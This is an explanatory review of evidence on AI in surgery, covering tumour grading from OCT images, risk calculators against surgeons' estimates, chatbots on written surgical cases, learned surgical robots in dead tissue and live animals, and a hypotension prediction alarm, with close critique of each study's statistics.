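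Zinatullin, Sovetsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Enhances Machine Learning Inference* that human input improved a model's reading of brain tumour images. The images came from optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to show the layers just below a tissue's surface.

The same method produced a much more striking figure in lung surgery, where the grade of a small cancer affects how much lung the surgeon removes. Removing part of a lobe is usually adequate if no more than 5 mm of the cancer is invasive, but a more invasive cancer often requires removing the whole lobe. In *Rapid On-Site AI-Assisted Grading for Lung Surgery Based on Optical Coherence Tomography*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) scanned freshly removed tissue from 12 patients, and a neural network classified the images as minimally invasive cancer, invasive cancer or normal lung. Judged by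 the final pathology reports, the network was 84.9% accurate and frozen section was 20% accurate. A review by Petrella and Rizzo (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, repeats the comparison and calls the AI's discrimination "markedly superior".

The 20% is nearly meaningless as a measure of frozen section's accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't show how they calculated it, but judging by their patient list, it probably covers only the five patients with minimally invasive cancer, one of whom frozen section graded correctly. It also graded all seven patients with invasive cancer correctly, so it was right in 8 of 12 cases overall, or 67%. Even for minimally invasive cancer alone, one success in five is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found accuracies of 37% to 95%.

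The 84.9% has a different problem, because it was calculated per image instead of per patient. The test set contained 9,987 images, but all 3,069 images of minimally invasive cancer came from one patient. Neighbouring slices of a tumour look very similar, so thousands of them add little information beyond the first few. Frozen section had correctly graded every tumour in the test set, and the two methods can be compared only on those tumours, so there were no human errors for the AI to improve on.

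The technique could still be valuable if it proves reliable, because the scan and analysis take from tens of seconds to a few minutes. A fair test would take one answer per patient from each method and compare both with the final report. If the true accuracies were 85% and 67%, about 85 patients per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a large hospital could easily run the test.

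A larger lung study used a fluorescent dye that collects in tumours. *Intraoperative Molecular Imaging in Thoracic Oncology*, a review, reports that Azari and colleagues built an algorithm to read the dye's glow and tested it on 61 consecutive patients. It identified 93.8% of malignant nodules with no false positives, in an average of 1.8 minutes, against 34 minutes for frozen section. This is much stronger evidence than the 12-patient study, but for an easier question, because the algorithm separated cancer from harmless nodules and did not grade the cancer. It was faster than frozen section, but these figures do not show that it was more accurate.

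In *3D deep learning versus the current methods for predicting tumor invasiveness*, a neural network was more accurate than human observers at judging from preoperative CT scans whether lung tumours were invasive, including nodules smaller than a centimetre. This helps with the initial plan but is less relevant once the surgeon has removed the tumour and can send it to a pathologist.

### Predicting deaths and complications

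A surgeon's estimate of how much a patient can withstand affects many choices, including whether to stop early or settle for a smaller operation. Researchers can check these estimates against patients' outcomes. In *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies of 33,657 patients in which surgeons estimated risk by judgement alone.

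Estimates of a patient's risk of death can be judged on ranking and calibration. Good ranking means giving higher risks to the patients who go on to die. Its usual measure is the C-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Good calibration means getting the overall level of risk right. A surgeon who doubled every estimate would rank patients just as well but be badly calibrated.

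Surgeons ranked patients by risk fairly well, but their estimates were poorly calibrated. Their C-statistics for deaths around the time of surgery ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in eight studies, and in each study at least one scoring tool did better. This comparison favors the tools, since one study tried many of them and another built its tool from the same patients used in the comparison. Many of the tools are ordinary statistical formulas, not AI. In five of the six studies where Yang, Mullan and colleagues could measure calibration, surgeons predicted too many deaths.

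POTTER, a machine-learning smartphone calculator for emergency surgery, provides the clearest comparison of AI with surgeons. *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023) compared its predictions with those of four surgeons for 150 patients from one large hospital. According to the review, POTTER's C-statistic was 0.88 and the surgeons' was 0.84, a gap that chance could easily explain. POTTER was much better calibrated. About 17% of the patients died. The surgeons predicted 2.19 times as many deaths, or roughly 37% of patients, while POTTER's prediction was almost exactly right.

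The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) describes the calculator as predicting outcomes better than surgeons. This comparison supports that claim more for the level of risk than for the ranking of patients by risk. The surgeons also worked from written summaries and never saw the patients, so they lacked whatever they would have learned at the bedside. But in a study of 5,099 heart operations, surgeons who did see their patients made the same kind of error, overestimating 30-day deaths by 64%, while the scoring tool overestimated them by 30%. The tool also ranked patients somewhat better (0.78 against 0.73).

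In the review, tools that combined the surgeon's estimate with the calculated score did best. This makes sense if surgeons notice things the formula leaves out, such as how frail a patient looks, but weigh them badly.

These comparisons mostly concern estimates made before the operation, but events during it can also help predict risk. Ahmed and colleagues describe a model, tested on data from 42,202 operations, that predicted major complications better by 4 to 7 percentage points when it used measurements from before and during the operation than when it used only those from before. That result doesn't show whether the model would predict complications better than a surgeon who had watched the same operation, because it compares only two versions of the model.

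A model can also predict outcomes well without being able to choose the best treatment. POTTER can estimate that a patient has a 17% chance of dying, but it was trained on outcomes after the treatment patients received, so it can't directly show whether a shorter operation would lower that chance.

### Chatbots against surgeons on written cases

Chatbots cover more of the decision than any of these tools because they can produce a diagnosis and a full plan. Their early results in chest surgery were very poor. *Chatbot Reliability in Managing Thoracic Surgical Clinical Scenarios* (2024) tested ChatGPT-4, Bard, Perplexity and Claude 2 on 12 cases, three times each. Critical failures occurred in 71% to 83% of scenarios, depending on the run, and the chatbots failed overall in all three runs.

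A 2025 follow-up by Bryan, Platz, Naunheim and Ferguson added 21 board-certified chest surgeons, who answered ten scenarios alongside four popular chatbots and did significantly better, according to Weiman and Behrman (2026) in *How Does AI Augment Surgeon Judgment and Creative Thinking Skills?*. Weiman and Behrman, both surgeons, were somewhat surprised that the chatbots did worse on well-known clinical situations, and suggest comparing them with surgeons in training. *Decoding high-order clinical correlations* found a similar gap on chest surgery questions, where a system built on GPT-4 scored 10.89 points below the average of three surgeons, though far above three engineers with no medical training.

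All of this is weak evidence about current models, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. No one seems to have repeated the 21-surgeon comparison with models from 2026, though it would take little work because the scenarios and the surgeons' scores already exist. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of older models in AnesTRACE, so it would be unwise to assume that the surgeons would still win.

In cardiology, a neighbouring field, a chatbot has outscored some doctors. *AI in the Hot Seat*, carried out in 2024, compared seven chatbots with five cardiologists who open blocked heart arteries, using 12 difficult heart attack scenarios. Thirty experienced cardiologists marked the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT averaged 87.4 and the doctors 80.7, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 13.37 points). ChatGPT was also the best of the seven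 chatbots, four of which did significantly worse than the doctors. The five cardiologists were early in their careers, whereas the chest surgeons who beat the chatbots were fully qualified, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* (Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models but did not compare them with clinicians. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered 42 invented cases, with similar average scores of 86.5%, 83.5% and 88.0%. The share of plans that could seriously harm the patient varied more, from 7.1% for Claude to 23.8% for Gemini, although with only 42 cases per model this difference could be due to chance.

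The models' plans were unsafe much more often when a limb had suddenly lost its blood supply (8 of 15 plans) than in all other conditions (9 of 111). The most common fault was advice to warm the limb, which appeared six times. This condition was also the most urgent in the set and the one the models most often misdiagnosed. A surgeon who saw only the 86% average would have little warning of this. But without surgeons' answers to the same cases, we can't tell whether a tired trainee working at night would do better.

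Few of these cases take place during an operation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Microsurgical Planning*, Shadid, Seth and colleagues (2025) tested language models on crises that do, such as a sudden clot in the artery feeding a transplanted piece of tissue. They report that the models' advice was mostly correct and resembled what a senior trainee might offer, but lacked detail specific to the case.

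A written scenario is also easier than the operating room in one way, because its author has already selected the relevant facts. In AnesTRACE, models that had to gather those facts often failed to get them all. Text also puts surgeons at a disadvantage, because they can't see or feel the tissue.

### When surgeons write the answer key

The tissue and risk studies used laboratory results or patient outcomes as the correct answer, while the studies of incision lines, critical views and written cases used other doctors' judgments. The source of the correct answer limits what a study can prove, however large the study is.

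Scoring a model on its agreement with surgeons cannot show that it decides better than they do. When surgeons move a flap of tissue from one part of the body to another, they inject a fluorescent dye to see which parts of the flap have enough blood and which to cut away. Shadid and colleagues describe a model that learned this from expert surgeons' judgements and then classified areas as "keep" or "excise" with more than 99% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with the experts, so if they tend to cut away tissue that would have survived, the model has learned to do the same and its mistakes count as correct answers. *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations* likewise measures how often a chatbot based on GPT-4 agreed with surgeons' decisions in the clinic, so the chatbot could not score higher by being right when the surgeons were wrong.

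Suppose software has to classify 100 tumours as invasive or non-invasive. A panel of surgeons gives its consensus on each, and final pathology shows that the panel was correct on 80 of them. One model learns from the panel's answers and another from pathology reports.

| | Agrees with the surgeons' consensus | Agrees with final pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of surgeons | 100 | 80 |
| Model trained on the panel's answers | 98 | 80 |
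| One typical surgeon | 90 | 74 |
| Model trained on pathology | 82 | 92 |

The model trained on pathology is right about 77 of the 80 tumours that the panel got right and 15 of the 20 that the panel got wrong, for a total of 92. It agrees with the panel on 82 tumours, the 77 that both got right and the 5 that both got wrong. In 15 of the 18 disagreements, the model is right and the surgeons are wrong. A test that treats the panel's consensus as the correct answer counts all 18 as errors and ranks the best performer last.

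In the table, the model trained on the panel's answers beats the typical surgeon in both columns, because a panel is usually better than one of its members. A consensus test can therefore give reasonable evidence that software would improve on an average surgeon, but it can't show that software is better than the panel. A model trained on many surgeons' answers might well outperform them by averaging out their random errors, but the test would count each improvement on the panel's answers as a mistake.

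Averaging surgeons' judgments does not correct errors they share, and the typical bile duct injury comes from such an error, a visual illusion. If several experts look at the same misleading picture and all mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, their consensus is wrong, and software trained on it will make the same mistake with high confidence.

Expert labels are also less reliable than a single score suggests. In the stomach surgery experiment, the three experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.64 for one expert and 0.84 for the average of all three, where 1 is perfect. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (2026), senior surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 heart surgery scenarios, then saw the reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6%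 the other way. The surgeons had missed some flaws at first (separate experiments have tested this kind of over-reliance). They may also have deferred to the reference answers, which another group of surgeons had written.

An answer key can also leave out good suggestions. Wijetunga and colleagues wrote the cases, drew up the key from guidelines and their own unit's consensus, and marked the answers together. In more than half of the cases, each model made useful suggestions that weren't in the key, such as screening for sleep apnoea. The panel noted these separately and didn't count them towards the score.

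Pathology and outcomes avoid much of this problem because they contain information that nobody had when the decision was made. But pathologists disagree about borderline tumours, and an outcome reflects luck and later care as well as the decision. Outcomes, like recordings, also exist only for the option the surgeon chose.

For perception, though, there are often better labels than surgeons' judgments. In gallbladder surgery, an X-ray with contrast in the ducts can show which duct is which. Researchers could use the X-ray findings to label video recorded before the X-ray, then ask both surgeons and software to name the ducts. If the software did better on the cases the surgeons got wrong, it would have correctly identified anatomy that they misread, which a measure of agreement with surgeons would count as an error. Randomised trials would still be needed to find out whether patients suffered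 fewer injuries.

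## Robots that choose and carry out surgical steps

A robot's choices affect the rest of the operation, unlike a model's answers in a test on recorded surgery. If the robot misplaces a clip, the next step starts with the clip in the wrong place. Several teams have tested such robots on dead tissue (ex vivo) and in living animals (in vivo). The robots moved instruments well, in some tasks more precisely than surgeons, but they had few decisions to make.

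### Stitching along a planned route

The best-known early system is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of bowel together. Axel Krieger, now a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, developed it with colleagues. In 2016 it stitched the bowel of a live pig, but through a large incision and with a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version did the same by keyhole surgery in four live pigs.

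The STAR team marked the bowel with spots that show up in near-infrared light. A camera located the spots in three dimensions, and software worked out where the stitches should go. A person approved the plan, and the robot then sewed by itself. The review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* therefore counts STAR as Level 3.

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that, in the four pigs, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did. But it placed only about two-thirds of them correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. Both results can be true, because a robot that detects a missed stitch and tries again can still finish with a very even row. Any advantage over surgeons was in carrying out the stitching. STAR did not choose the operation, and it depended on marks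 people had put on the tissue.

### Choosing the next step in words

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes more of the decisions itself as it performs the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal. Krieger's group developed it with partners at Stanford and the company Optosurgical. The system controls a da Vinci, a common surgical robot that a surgeon normally steers from a console. The team trained it by imitation learning, in which a robot learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations.

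SRT-H consists of two models. A high-level model chooses what to do, and a low-level model turns the choice into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the research, describes the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level model receives the five latest frames from the surgical camera. It names the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, with which movement.
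2. If no correction is needed, the name of the next step goes to the low-level model. Otherwise the correction goes instead, for example an instruction to move the right arm to the right.
3. The low-level model combines this instruction with pictures from the surgical camera and from two small cameras on the robot's wrists. It then generates about two seconds of movement.
4. The robot moves, new frames arrive, and the cycle starts again.

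The instructions are in ordinary words, so a person can override the high-level model by speaking. The team also used spoken corrections to train that model further.

Skilled operators make few errors, so a robot trained only on good performances has no example to follow after it misses a grasp. To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the operators deliberately put it into bad positions and recorded how to get out of them. In all, they recorded about 17 hours of work on 34 pig gallbladders, split into short sequences. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) reports about 18,000 sequences, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000.

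The team then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed all 17 tasks on each. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once until a correction directs it to only one. Nobody steered the robot, but people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors while it paused.

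The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. The team altered the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore measured only movement and can't show whose clips would have held better.

Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63% (95% confidence interval). Comparing the robot with surgeons on safety would require a much larger test. A robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations in a row without a major duct injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate of these injuries was below the surgeons' 0.3%.

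### How much of this is planning

The experiment showed that SRT-H could follow its own progress through a known routine and recover when a movement went wrong. This is a narrower finding than Krieger's claim, quoted in The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), that robots like this "truly understand surgical procedures". STAR's fixed plan allowed much less tracking and recovery. Recovery is essential in any long operation. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time and no error could be repaired, only 84% of operations would succeed.

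But the robot started after the hardest judgement, which is deciding whether the critical view of safety is good enough. Its 17 tasks also leave out clearing the tissue around the gallbladder's neck. The high-level model chooses among clipping and cutting steps and 18 kinds of corrective movement. It apparently has no instruction for stopping because the view is incomplete, or for removing only part of the gallbladder.

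The high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly predicted whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. Because it chooses a step every three seconds, 97% accuracy means about three wrong steps in five minutes. Most of these are probably harmless, such as moving to the next step a moment too early, and the model can correct them three seconds later. A wrong instruction to cut is more dangerous because the scissors can close within those three seconds.

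The robot performed part of an operation on organs the team had bought from a supplier, although The Robot Report's headline refers to a "realistic patient" and ZME Science's to a full operation. There was no blood flow, and no breathing to move the tissue. The researchers did pour on red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This reasonably tests whether a change in colour affects the models' performance, but it doesn't test bleeding, which continues and hides its source.

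### Removing a rabbit's appendix

In a living animal, a surgical robot has to deal with bleeding and breathing. The most informative live-animal experiment with a learned robot so far is reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026). The team, from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, trained a model to remove a rabbit's appendix (an appendectomy) with two general-purpose robot arms holding ordinary keyhole instruments.

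The demonstrations came from surgeons operating by hand. Robots like the da Vinci routinely record the surgeon's movements, but surgeons did about three-quarters of the keyhole abdominal operations in a US sample from 2012 to 2019 without a robot, and usually only the video of such operations survives. Yee and colleagues built a small sensor unit that fits on the shaft of a hand-held instrument and records the instrument's angle, its depth and whether its jaws are open. Surgeons used instruments with these sensors on four live rabbits. After the team removed faulty recordings, 849 demonstrations remained, a little over two hours in total. In most of them the surgeon rehearsed the cut with the current off, and the surgeon divided the appendix only in the last demonstration on each animal.

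The model receives the camera picture and the position of each instrument over the last fifth of a second. It predicts the next 16 small movements of both instruments, the robot carries out three of them, and the model predicts again. The model also controls the electric current that cuts and seals the tissue. Several safety checks must pass before the current turns on. For example, the model has to output the command for current twice in a row, and the jaws of the cutting instrument have to be closed.

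On a single day, the team ran the system on four other live rabbits:

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under machine control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest drift from the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not applicable |
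| Survived the week of observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed control to the robot. In the first three, the robot then gripped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the second instrument and cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints near their limit. A separate safety program stopped the arm before the model had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. The handover and the arm's control software caused this failure, so it is little evidence of how well the model works.

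Yee and colleagues also measured how far each instrument strayed from the small hole it passed through, since pushing sideways there can tear the abdominal wall. Under machine control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm. The system's limit was 5 mm, and every breach that day happened while a person was steering the arms remotely. The study wasn't designed to compare human and machine control, though, and the people may have been steering during setup or in harder positions.

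The machine was in control for only 66 seconds across the three operations, and three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Still, the robot made irreversible cuts in living animals, and all the animals recovered. Yee and colleagues believe it was the first time a learned model had controlled cutting current in a live animal. The model did so for at least three seconds in each of the three completed operations, and the surgeon had about that long to spot a bad cut and stop it. Later experiments have measured how fast people take over.

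### Moving well without knowing the phase

During those 66 seconds, the surgeon's one remaining job was to press a key to set the current phase of the procedure. Yee and colleagues divide the procedure into four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut and cutting. The surgeon had to set the phase because the model that moves the instruments can't identify it from only a fifth of a second of history. A second model was meant to identify it from the video, but in the live rabbits it matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as random guessing.

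The experiment therefore combined supervised autonomy within each phase with a human in the loop between phases. The robot didn't start cutting until the surgeon had selected the cutting phase. Yee and colleagues call this combination shared autonomy and explicitly don't claim full autonomy.

They blame the failure on the change of equipment, since the camera used with the robot produced pictures unlike those in the training recordings. The phase model had already failed this way on a rabbit cadaver, where it typically output the final phase within about ten seconds. It was designed to move only forward through the phases, which makes sense for a procedure with a fixed order but meant that it couldn't correct a premature jump.

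Training the phase model on better-matched images would help, but probably not enough. Yee and colleagues also tested the system in a simulation of the operation. When given the correct phase, it gripped, lifted and reached the cutting site safely in 81% of runs. The rate fell to 25% when the system relied on a phase model trained on the surgeons' videos, and was 38% when that model was trained on images from the simulation itself.

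One likely reason movement prediction still worked after the change of camera, while phase recognition didn't, is that the movement model also received the instruments' measured positions, which don't depend on the camera. Its errors were also short-lived because it made a new prediction about every 0.6 seconds, whereas one wrong jump by the phase model spoiled all its later predictions.

Phase recognition by AI seems to work on familiar equipment but fail easily elsewhere, which is a practical problem because hospitals use different cameras. SRT-H chose its next step correctly 97% of the time, but on the same kind of robot and organs it had learned from. The general-purpose models that did badly at phase recognition in SurgKnowBench saw only single frames, so their results don't show that the task is impossible for AI.

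The planning is also very modest, because the rabbit operation always had the same four phases in the same order. A surgeon who selects the cutting phase in doing so judges that the right tissue is between the jaws and is safe to cut. A phase model that matched the surgeon every time would have learned only when surgeons usually press the key, not how to make that judgment.

### Lower error, less safe behaviour

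Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their system in two ways. They used the standard test, which measures how far the model's predicted movements differ from the surgeon's in recordings it hasn't seen. They also ran each version 16 times in the simulation, where it acted on its own predictions. A run counted as a violation if an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point, which happened when the robot pushed too hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor of the simulated body.

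One set of versions differed only in how much of the image-reading network the team retrained on surgical demonstrations:

| Blocks of the network retrained | Average error on recordings | Simulated runs with a violation | Simulated runs that safely reached and gripped the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
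| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Each additional block retrained lowered the error on recordings, but the number of runs with violations rose from 1 of 16 to 11 of 16. Selecting the version with the lowest error on recordings would therefore have meant selecting the one in the table with the most violations.

A likely explanation is that, in playback, each prediction starts from a position the surgeon reached, no matter how wrong the previous prediction was. When the robot acts for itself, a small error takes it to a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error tends to be larger. A network fitted very closely to the demonstrations may do better in familiar positions and worse in unfamiliar ones. Skobelev and colleagues saw something similar when their larger adapters memorised the training operations.

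Another result shows that testing on recordings can miss a fault in the data. In the recordings from the cadaver sessions, the sensors registered an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than its angle. When the team corrected this delay, safe lifts in the simulation rose from 19% to 81%, but the error on recordings also rose slightly, from 0.138 to 0.148. The uncorrected version probably had the lower error because the test recordings contained the same delay.

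These results come from one team's simulation, with few runs per version. The simulation also overestimated violations for the version the team chose, which had them in 19% of simulated runs but none on the cadaver or in the live rabbits. A low violation rate isn't enough either, because a robot that does nothing has no violations. Even so, the finding is a strong reason to distrust any claim that a robot is safe because it accurately predicts surgeons' recorded movements, since an adequate test has to let the robot act.

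Success on dead tissue also may not carry over to live surgery. Yee and colleagues trained the model on cadaver demonstrations before the live ones. This helped when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but hardly at all when they used half or more. The result suggests that SRT-H would need new demonstrations before anyone tried it in a live pig. It doesn't quite show, as they conclude, that a robot for living tissue has to learn from living tissue, because they measured errors on recordings and had changed the cutting tool between the cadaver and live demonstrations.

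### Other robots in live animals

In most other live-animal work, the robot acts as an assistant. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that a robot had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels by itself in a live animal. The team trained the system by trial and error in a simulator, then transferred it directly to the real robot, without surgeon demonstrations or tissue markers. They see it as a possible third hand for the surgeon. The live subject was a pig weighing about 30 kg, although the headline of MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* could suggest a human patient.

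Holding the camera is an even safer task for a robot. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm kept the camera pointed at the surgeon's instruments in a live pig, and the surgeon could move the camera by a handle at any time. If the robot points the camera at the wrong place, the surgeon sees the mistake at once and usually has time to fix it.

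The clearest advantage over human hands comes from eye surgery. A Chinese Academy of Sciences system called ARISE injects drugs under the retina or into its tiny veins, where a fraction of a millimetre matters. Quast reports in *No Hands on Deck*, a law firm article, that every injection succeeded in a series of trials in pig eyes and live animals. Positioning errors were 80% smaller than by hand and 55% smaller than with a surgeon-steered robot. The trials measured how accurately ARISE hit its target, so they don't show whether a robot could decide that an eye needs an injection.

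The Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot makes the boldest claim. News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* relays the company's statement that its Toumai robot operated on a 30 kg pig on 24 December 2025, clamping and cutting the bile duct (presumably the cystic duct) without human intervention. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* says more cautiously that the robot carried out nearly the entire procedure. The robot got 88% of the steps right first time and corrected the others.

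If true, this goes further than SRT-H because the animal was alive. But the result comes from one pig, and Quast found no peer-reviewed paper on it. If the operation had 17 steps, like SRT-H's, an 88% success rate would mean that about two failed at first. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which steps went wrong, because a robot can retry a failed grip on the gallbladder in a few seconds but can't undo a cut through the wrong duct.

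### Humanoid robots steered by surgeons

The robots that probably attracted the most public attention in 2026 made no surgical decisions. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs while a senior surgeon steered its arms throughout from a console. The robot would be at Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale, like the conventional da Vinci.

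People also did some of the crucial work by hand. They clipped the cystic duct and tied off the artery with ordinary keyhole instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* and the American College of Surgeons both say that two humanoids performed one of the operations together. Liang and colleagues report that the second humanoid held the camera and some tissue for a brief part of the first operation, but that a human assistant did most of that work in both operations.

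The study is still useful for judging the hardware. In the first operation, the surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls and the team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times. In the second, those figures fell to 32 minutes and four times. Some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly in the second pig, and the team dealt with both. In a bench test, the instrument's tip was typically about 10 mm off when the robot traced a circle 8 cm across, whereas purpose-built surgical robots are accurate to roughly 1 mm. A surgeon watching the screen can compensate for much of that error, and software replacing the surgeon would have to do the same close to a duct only a few millimetres wide.

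### Patients

No published report seems to describe a robot using machine learning to choose and carry out a step on a patient's soft tissue. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, finds that surgeons keep the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, most commercial surgical robots are still at Level 0.

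Machines have, however, cut patients' soft tissue by themselves. Aquablation removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* noted in 2018 that it can complete the operation autonomously once a person has planned it on images. The orthopaedic robot that mills bone to an approved plan works similarly. Robots have therefore been cutting patients automatically for several years, but they do not yet revise the plan when they meet something unexpected.

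### Bleeding, odd anatomy and giving up

To handle heavy bleeding, a robot would have to notice the blood, find the source while blood covers the camera's view, choose between pressure, a clip and electric current, and act within seconds. None of these experiments tested a learned robot on this. The only bleeding any team described in detail was the minor bleed in the second humanoid operation, where a surgeon was in control.

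These robots have had little more testing on unusual anatomy. SRT-H succeeded on eight gallbladders of varying shape, but a sample that small will seldom include a rare variant. If 2% of animals had a misleading duct, the chance that none of the eight had one would be 85%. None of these studies included severe inflammation either.

No experiment required a robot to decide whether to abandon the plan. The closest case was the safety program that stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit, but it responded to the position of the robot's joints, not the rabbit's condition. The humanoid team did write rules for when to give up on the robot, but the surgeons had to apply them. They were to stop using the robot if the animal's circulation became unstable, if the surgeon couldn't see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot couldn't finish safely.

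The scoring in these studies would even count against a robot that stopped for a good reason. SRT-H succeeded when it finished all 17 tasks, and the fourth rabbit counts as an incomplete operation although stopping was the right response. Researchers could fix this fairly cheaply by hiding a duct behind fat or sticking it to the main duct in some dead organs and mixing these with normal ones. In the altered organs, a cut would count as a failure and a stop as a success. SRT-H's operators already staged mistakes and recorded how to recover from them, so they could also record cases in which the surgeon stops instead of cutting.

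## Trials of real-time AI in patients

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when AI takes part in their operations, which tests on recordings, dead tissue and animals can't. Researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without the AI, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the difference in care is the likely cause. Unlike tests on recordings, a trial also reflects whether clinicians notice the AI's warnings, believe them and act in time.

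Trials can measure how the operation went, such as the minutes of low blood pressure or the time taken to find an artery, or patient outcomes, such as kidney damage, bile duct injury and death. Researchers often choose the first kind, called process measures, because a small trial can detect a change in them, but a better process doesn't always lead to a better outcome. Trials of an AI system that predicts low blood pressure show how much results on the two kinds of measure can differ.

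### How the blood pressure alarm works

The Hypotension Prediction Index, from the American company Edwards Lifesciences, warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. Its developers define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. A monitor measures the pressure continuously through a thin tube in an artery, usually at the wrist, or with a finger cuff.

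Each heartbeat produces a pressure wave whose shape depends on how strongly the heart contracts, how tight the blood vessels are and how much blood fills them. The hope is that this shape changes while the body is still compensating, before the pressure drops. According to the 2022 editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, the developers screened more than 3,000 features of the circulation, kept 23, and trained the index on 1,334 patient records. The index uses logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The monitor updates the score every 20 seconds and usually sounds an alarm at 85.

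The alarm doesn't tell the anaesthetist what to do, so trials pair it with treatment rules. *Year in Review 2025* describes those that Habicher and colleagues used in 150 lung surgery patients, where the anaesthetist acted once the index reached 70:

1. If the amount of blood pumped per beat varied by 12% or more, the anaesthetist gave fluid, and continued only if the amount per beat then rose by at least 10%.
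2. If fluid didn't help and the heart was pumping too little, the anaesthetist started a drug that strengthens its contractions.
3. If the heart was pumping enough but the pressure was still 65 mmHg or lower, the anaesthetist gave a drug that tightens the blood vessels.

The AI therefore only makes the prediction. The treatment rules guide the decision, and a person gives the drugs.

### Fewer minutes of low pressure

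The best-known early trial, HYPE, randomised 60 patients having planned non-cardiac surgery in 2020. Ahmed and colleagues give the median time-weighted low pressure as 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg with standard care. This measure combines depth and duration:

time-weighted low pressure = (average mmHg below 65 × minutes below 65) ÷ minutes of surgery

In a four-hour operation, 0.44 mmHg is equivalent to about 11 minutes at 55 mmHg, and 0.10 mmHg to about two and a half minutes.

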